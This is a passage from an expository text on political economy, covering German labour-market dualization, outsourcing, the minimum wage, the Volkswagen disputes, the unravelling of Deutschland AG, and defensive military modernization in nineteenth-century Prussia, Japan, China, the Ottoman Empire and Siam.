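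Insiders could lose from this too. Previously, a well-paid toolmaker who had been out of work for two years would have received support based on his old wage. A government led by Social Democrats ended that support, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such parties simply protect insiders.

But skilled workers in western Germany rarely stayed unemployed for more than a year. Long-term unemployment was a much bigger problem in the east, where almost all the protests took place once the cuts began. Workers who kept their jobs also benefited, because unemployment insurance contributions fell from 6.5 percent of wages to 3.3 percent by 2008. In December 2007 the next government agreed to lengthen insurance benefits again for unemployed people over 50, which mainly helped those who had contributed for a long time.

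### What outsourcing does to wages

Outsourcing moved some jobs out of the protected core. In 1975 about 82 percent of retail establishments with more than 100 workers employed at least one cleaner, but by 2009 only about 20 percent did. *The Rise of Domestic Outsourcing* (Goldschmidt and Schmieder, 2016) estimates that the share of western German workers employed by cleaning, security and logistics contractors or temporary agencies rose from 2 percent in 1975 to almost 8 percent in 2008.

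To measure what outsourcing does to pay, Goldschmidt and Schmieder looked for workers whose employer changed while their job stayed the same. In 2005, for example, the carmaker Daimler transferred several canteens to a subsidiary, and the staff mostly kept working in the same kitchens. Comparing cleaners at a bank with cleaners at a contractor would not show the effect of outsourcing, because the bank may hire more experienced people.

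To find such cases, the economists searched social security records for groups of at least ten workers who left an establishment together and appeared the next year at a contractor for food, cleaning, security or logistics services. They counted only establishments that had at least 50 employees and stayed open. They found about 1,000 cases. They then matched each outsourced worker with a worker who had not been outsourced, was in the same occupation and industry, and had similar previous wages, job tenure and employer size.

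Within three years, the outsourced workers earned about 10 percent less than the comparison group, and the gap lasted for at least ten years. They worked as many days a year as before. Their pay fell only slightly when they changed employers, but then it hardly grew while the comparison group's pay kept rising.

Outsourced workers lost the extra pay that came with working for a generous employer. An establishment that paid its other staff 10 percent above the usual rate paid its cleaners, guards, canteen staff and logistics workers about 8 percent above it, which a contractor does not have to match. Establishments with high wages or a collective agreement were also more likely to outsource. A good agreement can therefore give an employer a reason to have fewer workers covered by it.

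Outsourced workers often lose their representatives as well as the agreement. Goldschmidt and Schmieder calculate that only about 6 percent of business service firms have a works council. A council at the original firm may resist outsourcing but cannot veto it, and its success depends on whether core workers will stand up for the cleaners.

The 10 percent estimate does not cover workers whom a firm dismisses and replaces with a contractor's staff. The dismissed workers may lose much more. The growth of outsourced cleaning, security and logistics accounts for only about 9 percent of the increase in German wage inequality since the 1980s.

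Foreign competition can affect workers such as cleaners, even though their services can't be imported. A carmaker under pressure from foreign rivals can cut what it spends on cleaning and leave its assembly workers' contracts alone. Because of this dualization, a researcher who studies only the exporters' own employees can miss the effects of trade.

### The minimum wage of 2015

Between 1995 and 2010, real wages in Germany rose by more than 10 percent near the top of the wage scale, hardly changed in the middle and fell by more than 10 percent near the bottom. In 2014, almost 15 percent of workers earned less than 8.50 euros an hour, the minimum wage introduced in January 2015. Many economists opposed the minimum wage, and two studies predicted that it could destroy up to 900,000 jobs.

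*Reallocation Effects of the Minimum Wage* (Dustmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) found no such loss. The economists compared workers who had earned less than 8.50 euros with workers who had earned between 12.50 and 20.50 euros, whom the minimum hardly affected. Low wages tend to grow faster than higher ones anyway, so they measured how much the difference in wage growth changed from 2011–13 to 2014–16.

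On this measure, the minimum wage raised low-paid workers' hourly pay by about 5 percent and their daily pay by about 9 percent. Daily pay rose more because some people moved from mini-jobs or part-time work to full-time work. Low-paid workers were no less likely than before to stay employed. In a comparison of 401 local areas, employment also did not fall in those where the minimum wage affected the most people.

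Up to 17 percent of the increase in daily pay came from workers who moved to better-paying employers. Some of these workers had to travel further to work. Businesses with fewer than three employees were more likely to close in heavily affected areas. Rehn and Meidner had wanted a common wage to have much the same effect in Sweden.

Inequality had started to fall after 2010, before the minimum wage took effect, so the minimum wage accounts for only part of the decline. It also left differences in rights unchanged, giving agency workers no protection against losing an assignment and mini-jobbers no unemployment insurance. Dualization therefore shrank more in pay than in security.

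### Why Denmark divided its workers less

Denmark spread protection more widely by giving permanent workers less job security. A Danish welder with a permanent contract therefore has her own reasons to want flexicurity's benefits and retraining, while a German welder with strong dismissal protection may see the same programmes mainly as a tax.

Rueda reports other findings that fit this explanation. Insiders support spending on training and benefits much more when they feel at risk of unemployment, and social democratic governments are then more likely to increase that spending. These results come from comparisons across several countries, so they do not prove that easy dismissal produced Denmark's policies. Strong unions and the wider coalitions that Thelen describes could also explain those policies.

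Sweden has stricter dismissal rules than Denmark and has had more trouble. The crisis of the 1990s left it with many more outsiders. David Rueda and Johannes Lindvall argue that the Social Democrats could no longer satisfy both insiders and outsiders and lost votes as a result (University of Oxford, *Dr David Rueda and Dr Johannes Lindvall assess Swedens insider-outsider politics*). Nordic institutions may limit dualization, but they do not rule it out.

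### What insiders could defend at Volkswagen

Volkswagen's workforce is among the most powerful in Germany. Lower Saxony, the company's second-largest shareholder, has often sided with the employee half of the supervisory board. When it does, the two have a majority, and the chair's casting vote is of little use to the other shareholders.

In late 2024 Volkswagen's management threatened to close German plants, and about 100,000 employees joined two rounds of strikes. The agreement of 20 December kept all ten plants open and guaranteed jobs until the end of 2030 (Alaniz 2024, *Volkswagen Strikes a Deal With Union, Won't Close Factories After All*). In return, the workforce gave up some bonuses and most pay rises for several years. The agreement also cut annual capacity in Germany by 734,000 cars (Huxiu 2026, *大众汽车的“治理危机”与“生死摊牌”*), and Volkswagen planned to move Golf production to Mexico from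 2027.

Volkswagen planned to cut more than 35,000 jobs by 2030, about a quarter of the German workforce covered by the deal. The cuts would come through early retirement and other voluntary departures, so current employees could keep their jobs, while younger people who might have replaced them would find fewer openings.

Management soon sought further cuts. In May 2026 the union and works council insisted that the agreement still ruled out plant closures, according to cash.ch's *IG Metall und Betriebsrat*. The Osnabrück plant, with about 2,300 workers, had no new model to build after mid-2027. In July the supervisory board rejected a tougher restructuring plan by 12 votes to 7, with employee representatives and Lower Saxony opposing it. Autohaus's *Krise bei VW* reported that the works council again ruled out compulsory redundancies in August.

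In early September the board unanimously approved a revised plan (ntv, *VW-Arbeitnehmer geben viel preis*, 2026). Volkswagen will cut about 50,000 positions worldwide, in addition to 50,000 cuts already under way (Amann, Steitz and Dey, *Volkswagen flags 50,000 job cuts across group as board approves turnaround plan*, 2026). The plants in Emden, Zwickau, Neckarsulm and Hannover face a gradual phase-out from 2031, though the company will look for alternatives. The plan also limits the supervisory board's influence on key decisions. Labour leaders defended the compromise, saying it had prevented a "dangerous escalation" (The Irish Times, *Volkswagen approves plan to cut 50,000 jobs in broad overhaul*, 2026).

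The phase-out would begin just after the 2024 job guarantee expires. Volkswagen's employees had enough power to delay closures and win time for voluntary departures, but they could not prevent job cuts. They also had to give up some of the board influence that had helped them win those terms. Workers at firms without a friendly state government among the shareholders would probably have won less.

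### Whose protection persisted

German dismissal protection persisted for permanent staff in large firms. But if Palier and Thelen are right, it survived partly because firms could adjust by using agency workers, contractors and early retirement. Its survival does not show that German firms could have afforded the same protection for everyone who worked for them.

The race-to-the-bottom game leaves out the possibility that a government keeps strict rules for some workers and adopts lax ones for others. An employer can then keep the benefits of a secure, skilled workforce on the assembly line while paying less for cleaners. An index that averages the two sets of rules would show moderate protection, although many permanent employees have much more and many agency workers have much less.

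## Shareholder value and the end of German corporate networks

German employees have kept their board seats and works councils, but the companies they work for now have different owners. For most of the twentieth century, a small group of banks and insurers held large blocks of shares in German industry and in one another. Their executives sat on the supervisory boards of companies these firms partly owned. Germans often call this network Deutschland AG, or Germany Inc., and it shrank rapidly from the mid-1990s. Hall and Soskice had argued that patient investors and secure jobs support each other, so Germany is a good place to see what happens when a country loses much of its patient investment and tries to keep jobs secure.

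### How Deutschland AG protected managers

In 1996, shareholdings connected 60 of the 100 largest German companies in a single network, as Höpner and Krempel (2003) show in *The Politics of the German Company Network*. Banks and insurers were at its centre. Deutsche Bank and the insurer Allianz, for example, owned shares in each other. Shared board members linked even more firms. Beyer (2013) reports that in 1992 they connected over 90 percent of the 616 largest companies, at least indirectly.

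A large bank could influence a company in several ways at once. It lent the company money, owned some of its shares, had a seat on its supervisory board and cast votes for small shareholders who kept their shares in custody at the bank. The big banks even controlled large blocks of votes at their own shareholders' meetings.

This protected managers from hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes by buying its owners' shares. In the early 1990s the Italian tyre maker Pirelli tried to take over its German rival Continental, and Deutsche Bank bought more Continental shares to help the managers resist. In the 1970s, when oil-exporting countries were buying stakes in German industry, several companies close to Deutsche Bank, including the engineering group Mannesmann, had adopted unequal voting rights to keep unwanted investors from gaining control.

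Secrecy also helped, since until 1965 a bank did not have to disclose even a stake of more than 25 percent. In 1959 Deutsche Bank tried to merge BMW with Mercedes-Benz. The chairman of BMW's supervisory board, who came from the bank, had to admit to BMW's shareholders that the bank owned a quarter of Mercedes, and they voted against the merger.

Tax law discouraged the banks from selling. Dividends from stakes above 25 percent were tax-free, but the state heavily taxed profits from selling them. Suppose a bank paid 10 million euros for shares that are now worth 110 million and pay 4.4 million a year in dividends, a return of 4 percent. If the state takes half of the gain, selling leaves the bank with 60 million. The bank would then have to earn more than 7.3 percent elsewhere to make the sale worthwhile, compared with more than 4 percent if the gain were untaxed.

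Domestic politics nearly ended the network. In 1979 a government commission recommended barring banks from owning more than a quarter of an industrial company, and the economics minister wanted a limit of 15 percent. Höpner and Krempel think only the collapse of the governing coalition in 1982 saved the banks from such a law. Helmut Kohl's new government instead extended the tax exemption for dividends to stakes as small as 10 percent.

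### How the network came apart

By then the banks and insurers had begun competing with each other. When Deutsche Bank announced in 1988 that it would sell life insurance, the head of Allianz left the bank's advisory circle. The big banks also wanted to expand in international investment banking, which includes advising companies on takeovers. A bank known for defending German managers against bidders would have had trouble winning this business.

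In 1997 Deutsche Bank supported a hostile takeover for the first time, when the steelmaker Krupp bid for its rival Thyssen. The bank used its seat on Thyssen's supervisory board to help arrange the bid. In Streeck and Thelen's terms this was conversion, because the bank used a tie that had once protected managers to help a hostile bidder.

The government removed other protections. The Corporate Governance and Transparency Act of 1998, known as KonTraG, abolished unequal voting rights and allowed companies to buy back their own shares and pay executives in stock options. The Social Democrats, then in opposition, wanted to go further and limit a bank's stake in any industrial company to 5 percent. They favoured more liberalization than the Christian Democrats, an attitude that *Corporate Governance Reform and the German Party Paradox* by Höpner (2006) traces to the period after the Second World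 War. Höpner and Krempel attribute it partly to the big companies' collaboration with the Nazis.

In November 1999 the British mobile phone company Vodafone made a hostile bid for Mannesmann, by then a large phone operator. Mannesmann's managers gave in the following February, after Vodafone raised its offer to about 180 billion euros in its own shares. The voting restrictions that might have protected Mannesmann were due to end under the law of 1998, and no friendly bank held enough shares to stop the sale. Employee representatives sat on the supervisory board, but shareholders decide for themselves whether to accept a bid. According to Heinze (2004), the takeover started a debate about whether Germany was moving towards the Anglo-Saxon system, in which outside investors discipline managers. Vodafone's German subsidiaries remained subject to German codetermination law.

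The Social Democrats, who took office in 1998, passed a tax reform in 2000 that abolished the tax on companies' profits from selling large shareholdings, starting in 2002. The Christian Democrats called it a gift to the banks, and their candidate for chancellor promised in 2002 to bring the tax back but lost the election.

Much of the network had disappeared before the tax did:

| Among the 100 largest companies | 1996 | 2000 |
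|---|---|---|
| Companies connected in one network | 60 | 41 |
| Shareholdings in each other | 168 | 80 |
| Shareholdings within the connected network | 143 | 72 |
| Size of the stakes, by the net value added they represent | 100 | 86 |

The number of shareholdings fell by more than half, but the economic activity they represented fell by only 14 percent. The average remaining stake was therefore about 80 percent larger. Mergers account for some of the decline, since a shareholding between two companies disappears when they combine. Only 23 of the companies in the network can be compared directly between the two years. Höpner and Krempel report that banks and industrial companies continued to cut ties until 2003, and that the tax reform sped this up.

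Foreign investors had become more important in the meantime. EY's *Wem gehört der DAX?* (2019) reports on 23 companies in the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. On average, investors abroad held 48 percent of these companies' stock in 2005 and 58 percent in the report's latest figures. The index has since grown to 40 companies. Foreigners held 51 percent of their stock in 2023, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Study on the Leading Index*, which also uses EY's data. Germans held 33.6 percent, and the owners of the rest are unknown. The 58 and 51 percent figures cover different sets of companies, so they do not show that foreign ownership has fallen.

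German ownership is much lower among institutional investors, such as funds and insurers. At the end of 2025, German institutions held 11.8 percent of the DAX shares owned by institutions, and North American institutions held 41.9 percent (Schmal 2026). Index funds, which buy every company in an index, held 27.5 percent. They are patient in that they rarely sell a company while it remains in the index, but they are unlikely to defend its managers against a good takeover offer.

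The state has replaced some of the network's protection. Since 2009 the Economics Ministry has been able to review whether purchases of German companies by investors from outside the European Economic Area endanger public order or security, according to Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb). A law in force since 2002 also lets managers resist a takeover if the supervisory board approves, which gives employee representatives a say. Neither measure rules out a takeover from within Europe. In April 2026, Commerzbank, once part of the network's core, was trying to fend off a takeover by the Italian bank UniCredit. It also planned to raise its dividend by 61 percent, according to Swissinfo's *Dividendenrekord erwartet*. German banks had just had a record year, but a higher dividend also gives shareholders a reason to keep their shares.

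### The predicted victory of shareholder value

Hansmann and Kraakman (2001), in *The End of History for Corporate Law*, predicted that company law would converge on a single model in which managers act only in the interests of shareholders. Employees would rely on contracts and labour law for protection rather than on a role in running the firm. Hansmann and Kraakman expected competition to help, because companies that put shareholders first would raise capital more cheaply and abandon bad investments sooner. Hutchison (2025), in *Reassessing the End of History*, notes that supporters of other models have forcefully contested the claim ever since.

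German law has only partly followed the prediction. The reforms of the 1990s gave investors better information and more equal votes, much as Hansmann and Kraakman expected. But parliament kept employees' board seats, which their model excludes.

Höpner (2001), in *Corporate Governance in Transition*, distinguishes between how a company talks about shareholder value, runs its operations and pays its managers. Fiss and Zajac (2004) compared talk with practice at 112 of the largest listed German companies. None endorsed shareholder value in its annual report in 1990, but more than 60 percent had by 2000.

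Fiss and Zajac then checked whether these companies had adopted any of three practices that usually go with the doctrine: managing and rewarding performance by the value created for shareholders, giving executives stock options, and using international accounting standards. Many had adopted only one or two, and a substantial number had adopted none. On average over the sample years, each practice was in use at only about 26 to 32 percent of the companies that had endorsed shareholder value.

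Companies were more likely to endorse shareholder value if one of their large shareholders was a bank or firm that had already done so. Young chief executives with degrees in economics or law were also more likely to favour it. Companies under more market pressure, because they relied more on the stock market, sold more abroad or had more dispersed owners, were not significantly more likely to endorse it.

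Deutsche Bank, Dresdner Bank and Commerzbank accounted for almost all of the effect of bank ownership. In the full model, each step up in the size of one of these banks' stakes, for example from below 5 percent to above it, multiplied the odds that a company would endorse shareholder value by nearly ten. But the distribution of the data implies that only about half a dozen of the 684 yearly observations involved one of them, so the exact figure is unreliable. The direction of the effect fits Höpner and Krempel's account, in which the banks at the centre of the old network turned to the capital market and led other companies to do the same.

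Capital markets may still have been important despite these results. Fiss and Zajac compared companies with each other and adjusted for the year, so their comparison would miss any pressure that foreign investors put on all large German companies at once. Their data also end in 2000, and companies that only talked about shareholder value then may have acted on it later. For instance, EU rules have required listed groups to use international accounting standards since 2005, so using them no longer distinguishes committed companies from the rest.

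### A test of complementarity

If patient finance and secure jobs need each other, losing one should undermine the other. How strongly depends on how well an economy can do with only one of them. The following invented figures for output come from the two examples used earlier to explain complementarity:

| | Both institutions | Secure jobs only | Long-term finance only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
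| Tight complementarity | 11 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Loose complementarity | 15 | 11 | 12 | 10 |

Long-term finance and secure jobs are complementary in both economies. If foreign competition ended long-term finance, giving up secure jobs would raise output from 7 to 10 in the first economy but reduce it from 11 to 10 in the second. Labour institutions can therefore be expected to change along with finance only if the two are tightly complementary, as in the first economy.

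More than 25 years after the Mannesmann takeover, the 1976 Codetermination Act is still in force and still requires parity boards. Permanent employees of large firms have also kept most of their protection against dismissal. This is strong evidence against a version of the theory in which losing patient finance quickly destroys codetermination.

But Germany kept some patient finance. Medium-sized firms had never relied much on the stock market, and Fiss and Zajac describe them as almost entirely dependent on credit. Some large companies still have owners who are unlikely to sell. At Volkswagen, for example, the Porsche and Piëch families control most of the votes and Lower Saxony has a fifth. Volkswagen employees' success in delaying plant closures is therefore weak evidence of what happens when such owners leave. Strategic investors such as families, companies and governments held 21.2 percent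 of DAX shares at the end of 2025, down 3.7 percentage points from a year earlier.

### Hybrid, decay or weak complementarity

Germany may have a stable hybrid of shareholder-oriented finance and negotiated labour relations. The two can be more compatible than Hall and Soskice expected. Better accounts and disclosure are useful to employee representatives on supervisory boards as well as to investors, and the unions had never regarded the bankers' network as their ally. Managers can promise investors higher returns and still bargain with the works council over how to achieve them. Many large manufacturers did this partly by using agency workers and contractors, so some of the burden of the compromise fell on workers outside the negotiations.

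Another possibility is that worker representation is slowly decaying, since bargaining coverage and the share of large companies with parity boards have both fallen. If the institutions are tightly complementary, 25 years may be too short a test, because repealing a law or breaking a union takes longer than selling shares. The DAX companies expected to pay record dividends of about 55.3 billion euros in 2026, the year Volkswagen announced further job cuts. However, Swissinfo points out that these companies earn most of their revenue abroad, so high dividends do not prove that shareholders gained at German workers' expense.

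The loss of patient finance also does not explain where German labour institutions have mostly decayed. If it had caused the decay, large listed companies should have abandoned these institutions first. Instead, small metalworking firms led the exit from employer associations, and parity boards are especially rare among retailers and cleaning companies. Few of these firms lost a protective bank or faced a takeover bid like Vodafone's.

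Complementarity may also have been weaker than Hall and Soskice claimed, or may have weakened before the network did. Höpner and Krempel cite Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid, who found that bank ownership slightly improved companies' performance in 1974 but no longer did by 1985. Another study, of 361 companies between 1991 and 1996, found that those with more concentrated ownership were less profitable. These are correlations, and banks may have kept larger stakes in companies that were in trouble. But if large shareholders had stopped adding value, companies lost little when those shareholders sold their stakes.

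Banks may also have mattered less for financing than their power suggested. When the network was forming, companies paid for investment mainly out of retained profits. A company that finances itself this way can keep its skilled workers through a recession without a patient bank, as long as its shareholders do not demand the money or sell their shares to someone who will.

Weak complementarity explains the evidence best because it accounts for both the survival of codetermination and why labour institutions eroded most in firms outside the network. It is compatible with a hybrid among large manufacturers. This does not show that the hybrid performs as well as the old system did, because nobody can observe how German companies would have developed under their old owners. A better test would follow companies that lost a protective shareholder and compare their job security, training and use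 of agency workers with those of similar companies that kept one.

### Why competition for capital changed more

German exporters had faced intense competition for decades without giving up codetermination, yet the ownership network halved in four years. Part of the reason is that corporate governance matters more to investors than to customers. Someone who buys a German car judges its price and quality, which the manufacturer can improve in many ways without changing who sits on its board. A share carries a vote and a claim on the company's profits, so rules about accounts, voting rights and takeovers directly affect its value.

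Investors can refuse to buy shares in a company whose accounts they do not trust. Codetermination, which gives employees seats on the board, matters to investors only if it reduces their return, and it seems to have little effect on that. Investors therefore had a strong reason to demand disclosure and equal voting rights, but less reason to push to abolish codetermination.

The banks also faced international competition. Manufacturers could adapt to foreign rivals by moving to more expensive products, but the banks' new product, advice on takeovers, was incompatible with protecting their old clients. This competition therefore turned the banks against the network they had done the most to hold together. It was competition to sell a financial service as much as to attract capital.

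A few banks and insurers could also dismantle the network by selling shares, without asking parliament or the workforce. Each sale made the network less useful to the remaining members, since they could no longer count on others to help rescue a company in trouble. When the construction group Holzmann was close to bankruptcy in 1999, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder struggled to persuade the banks to put in more money. Codetermination, by contrast, is a legal right that a company cannot sell, and it has millions of beneficiaries as well as unions to defend it. The network had few defenders, and Schröder's party had wanted to break it up.

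## Military competition and defensive modernization

German banks gave up the old corporate network because they expected to earn more without it. Keeping it might have reduced their profits, but Germany would have remained independent. A state that loses a war may lose its independence, so war could make states alike even where trade does not. Governments that feared conquest have often reformed their armies, finances and administration to survive against stronger rivals, a process called defensive modernization.

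### Imitation, elimination and survival

Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known version of the argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No world government protects states from each other, so each has to look after itself. If one finds a better way to fight, its rivals must copy it or risk defeat. Waltz therefore expected competitors to become more alike, above all in their weapons and strategies. But he also noted that states disappear far less often than firms, which suggests that states become alike more by copying than by elimination.

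Charles Tilly applied the argument to states' internal organization in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). To get the soldiers and money they needed for war, rulers had to build administrations and bargain with their subjects. Russian rulers forced peasants to hand over resources, while Venice and the Dutch cities paid for soldiers with merchants' capital. France and England combined the two methods. Tilly argued that as armies grew, states that combined them won more wars, and other states adopted the combination or lost their independence.

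States became alike slowly. Hendrik Spruyt's *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994) notes that territorial states like France coexisted for centuries with city-states and leagues of trading towns. The Hanseatic League, an association of mostly German towns, defeated the king of Denmark in 1370 and held its last general assembly in 1669. Venice remained independent until 1797. Spruyt doubts that territorial states prevailed because of battles. A king could standardize coins and measures across his territory and sign a treaty that bound everyone in it, while the League could not make its towns keep an agreement. Rulers therefore preferred to deal with other territorial states. If Spruyt is right, states became alike partly because they had to trade and negotiate with each other.

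### When money began to win wars

Medieval Europeans also fought constantly, but their wars did not produce strong central governments. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, attribute the difference to the rising cost of war. After 1400, cannon could quickly break the walls of a medieval castle. Rulers responded by building low fortresses of earth and brick, which could withstand cannon fire but were very expensive, and they began to keep trained soldiers year-round. War regularly took up 80 percent or more of government spending.

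Their model shows why the cost matters. Suppose that a richer ruler has a revenue of 60 and a poorer one has 40. The winner of a war takes both revenues, but the fighting destroys a tenth of the total, which leaves 90. The numbers are invented:

| Richer ruler's chance of winning | Richer ruler's expected revenue (60 in peace) | Poorer ruler's expected revenue (40 in peace) | Who gains by attacking |
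|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 45 | The poorer ruler |
| 60% | 54 | 36 | Nobody |
| 80% | 72 | 18 | The richer ruler |

If money hardly affects who wins wars, a ruler who builds an efficient tax system mainly becomes a more tempting target, so the danger of war discourages reform. If money matters more, a ruler with a united country has good reason to raise taxes, but one whose nobles or provinces resist taxation may be too far behind for catching up to be worthwhile. The same threat then makes states diverge. Gennaioli and Voth expect all states to build up their administrations only when money matters a great deal.

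European tax records fit this account. In the early sixteenth century, the English government collected about 1.5 days' urban wages per person each year, and by the late eighteenth century it collected 15.5. In the Ottoman Empire, the figure fell from 1.7 to 1.5. Poland's revenue was half of England's in 1500 but 5 percent of it in 1780. Any member of the Polish assembly of nobles could block a reform, and by 1795 Austria, Prussia and Russia had divided the whole country among themselves.

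Gennaioli and Voth also looked for states that gave up competing, which they identified by a fall in tax revenue relative to wages from one fifty-year period to the next. The share of more uniform states with such a fall rose from zero before 1650 to 12.5 percent afterwards. Among states that were larger, more diverse or formed from more predecessors, the share rose from 12.5 to 33 percent. The sample covers only 17 states, so these percentages reflect just a few cases.

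Gennaioli and Voth's evidence that money came to matter more for winning battles is weaker than it first appears. In 374 battles between 1500 and 1800, the richer side won less than half the time before 1650 and clearly more often afterwards. But when they controlled for population, allies and naval battles, the estimated effect of revenue was 0.45 before 1650 and 0.62 afterwards. The earlier figure is based on only 38 battles, and the difference between the two is well within the margin of error. Gennaioli and Voth say they are checking whether the data fit their theory, not proving cause and effect.

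### How often states died

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal uses "state death" to mean a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Fazal (2022) writes in *The Return of Conquest?* that a state died every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, more than 40 in all, when the world had about a third as many states as today. About a quarter of the states of that period died violently at some point.

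Elimination on this scale could have changed what kinds of state existed only if badly organized states died more often than others. In *State Death*, Fazal finds that geography mattered a great deal. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were the most likely to disappear because each rival feared that the other would take them first. A state may collect taxes well and still be in this position. Diplomatic ties also made a difference. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Punjab but never opened embassies there, and it often invaded them afterwards.

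Conquest of whole states has been rare since 1945. Fazal attributes this mainly to a norm against taking territory by force, which the United States promoted and the United Nations Charter contains. She adds that nuclear weapons made great powers more cautious and that trade gave countries access to resources they might once have seized. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest after 1945* (Altman 2020) shows that attempts to take parts of states remained much more common than earlier research had suggested. A government today may therefore fear losing a province more than losing its independence, although Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 revived the fear of losing independence.

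The political scientist Douglas Lemke has collected data going back to 1810 on both recognized states and territories without international recognition, such as Somaliland. Gleditsch reports in a review of Lemke's book that defeat raised the risk of death for both. But the decline after 1945 seems to have been larger for the unrecognized territories. This fits poorly with an explanation based on the norm, which should protect recognized states the most.

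The decline in conquest also suggests how the threat of it had constrained rulers. Fazal cites Boaz Atzili's argument that once borders were secure, the leaders of weak states no longer had to defend them. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army against his neighbours, whereas a ruler who did the same in Tilly's Europe would have risked conquest.

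State death was also often temporary. About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later returned, and Fazal finds that nationalist resistance makes a return more likely. Poland regained independence in 1918, after more than a century.

### Prussia after 1806

Nineteenth-century reformers mostly chose from the same short list of institutions, which included conscription, a general staff to plan wars in peacetime, regular taxes and state schools. They adopted them to very different degrees:

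| State | Army | Taxes and schools | What stayed different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia, after 1806 | Universal service, staff officers who planned in peacetime | New taxes on trades, reformed schools and universities | No national parliament until the late 1840s |
| Japan, after 1868 | Conscription, a general staff on the German model | National land tax, compulsory schooling | An emperor with supreme command of the armed forces |
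| China, 1861–95 | Western weapons, arsenals, military academies | Little change to either | Traditional examinations for officials, provincial armies |
| Ottoman Empire, after 1826 | New conscript army, European advisers | Repeated tax reforms, a plan for state schools | Separate rules for religious communities |
| Siam, from the 1890s | Conscription (1905) | Central tax collection, compulsory schooling (1921) | Absolute monarchy until 1932 |

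Prussia had been one of the great successes of the eighteenth century. Its army grew from 37,000 men in 1700 to 181,000 in 1780, and after seizing Silesia from Austria, the kingdom used salaried officials to more than double the province's taxes. But in October 1806 Napoleon destroyed the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt. Prussia lost about half its territory and people in the peace treaty, and France later limited its army to 42,000 men.

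The Prussian reformers around Gerhard von Scharnhorst concluded that French soldiers fought better because they had a stake in their country. In 1807 the king signed an edict that ended hereditary serfdom, and the next year he opened officers' commissions to educated commoners. Prussia's conscription law of 1814 went further than the French one because it did not let rich men pay for substitutes.

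The Prussian government did not copy the political changes that had given French citizens their stake. The king promised a constitution but never granted one. Nobles still dominated the officer corps, and in the eastern provinces they kept their exemption from land tax until 1861.

After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, foreign armies began to set up general staffs like the Prussian one. In 1872 France stopped letting conscripts pay substitutes to serve in their place. By then the French and Prussian armies resembled each other more than they had in 1806, but France had become a republic while Prussia was still a monarchy.

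### Why Japan reformed and China did not

Japan built a modern state before China did, although China looked better prepared for reform in 1850. A central bureaucracy governed China's 14 million square kilometres, while the shogun, Japan's most powerful lord, directly ruled only 15 percent of his country. About 260 local lords controlled the rest, with their own armies, taxes and laws. In *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence*, Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018) ask why Japan modernized first.

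China and Japan both faced Western navies. Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42, and in 1853 an American squadron demanded that Japan open its ports. In 1868 four of the larger Japanese domains overthrew the shogun. The new government turned the domains into prefectures, and between 1871 and 1873 it introduced a national currency, a land tax, public education and conscription. Many Japanese resisted. The government crushed revolts by some peasants who had heard rumours that it was sending their blood to foreigners through the telegraph lines, and in 1877 it crushed an uprising by samurai who had lost their stipends and the right to carry swords.

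Chinese officials also built shipyards, arsenals and machine factories from the 1860s, but they left landownership and schooling largely alone. Conservatives at court called the reformers traitors. The country's first working railway, 14.5 kilometres long, was gone by 1877 after local unrest. In 1894–95 Japan defeated China and took Taiwan.

Koyama and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the two countries and the directions from which they were threatened. For centuries China's main enemies had come from the northern steppe, and a single government with its capital in the north could deal with them. Then the British and French came by sea in the south while Russia advanced by land.

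A simplified version of their model shows why this mattered. Suppose a country is a line, and its government needs a strength of 10 at any border under attack. Strength falls by 1 for each unit of distance from the capital. Every government costs 20 to run, plus the square of its strength at the capital. The table gives the total cost of defence, again with invented numbers:

| | Small country (length 4) | Large country (length 20) |
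|---|---|---|
| Threat at one end, one government | 120 | 120 |
| Threat at one end, two governments | 140 | 140 |
| Threats at both ends, one government | 164 | 420 |
| Threats at both ends, two governments | 240 | 240 |

Against a threat at one end, a single government is cheaper in both countries, because it can put its capital at that border. If threats come from both ends, a single government does best with its capital in the middle. In the small country, that capital is 2 units from each border and needs a strength of 12, but in the large one it is 10 units away and needs 20. The small country should therefore centralize, as Japan did, while the large one would do better to divide its defence.

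China's rulers gave the provinces more control over taxes and armies, but they feared losing power and kept the final say on important matters. After 1901 they announced reforms like Japan's, including provincial assemblies. When soldiers mutinied in Wuchang in 1911, these assemblies helped the provinces declare independence, and the dynasty fell the next year. So copying a successful rival can itself endanger a government.

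This explains the two cases well, but Japan and China differed in more than size and geography. For example, the Qing emperors were Manchus who ruled a mostly Chinese population, which gave them another reason to distrust the provinces. Koyama and colleagues suggest that the model also fits Korea and Vietnam, which were too weak to defend themselves, and the Russian and Ottoman empires, which were too large to reform easily. With so few countries, it is hard to separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences.

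### The Ottoman Empire and Siam

Ottoman reformers had to defeat the Janissaries, the old standing troops, before they could modernize the army. Sultan Selim III created a new infantry in the 1790s, but the Janissaries helped to overthrow him in 1807. Mahmud II, who became sultan in 1808, had thousands of Janissaries killed in 1826 and then built a conscript army with European advisers.

Paying for the Ottoman military reforms was harder. The government had long sold the right to collect taxes to private tax farmers, who kept whatever they raised above the price. A decree of 1839 promised to end this, but the salaried collectors who replaced the tax farmers brought in too little, and the government restored tax farming within a few years. Conscription also remained incomplete, since until 1909 most non-Muslims paid a tax instead of serving. The empire lost most of its European provinces and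 did not survive the First World War, but officers from its reformed military schools led the war that created the Turkish Republic.

Siam, now Thailand, kept its independence with a much weaker army. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam had to give up its lands east of the Mekong. King Chulalongkorn replaced hereditary provincial rulers with salaried officials and brought taxation under central control. These reforms helped him govern his remaining territory, but he still could not beat a European army, and between 1904 and 1909 he gave up more land to France and Britain.

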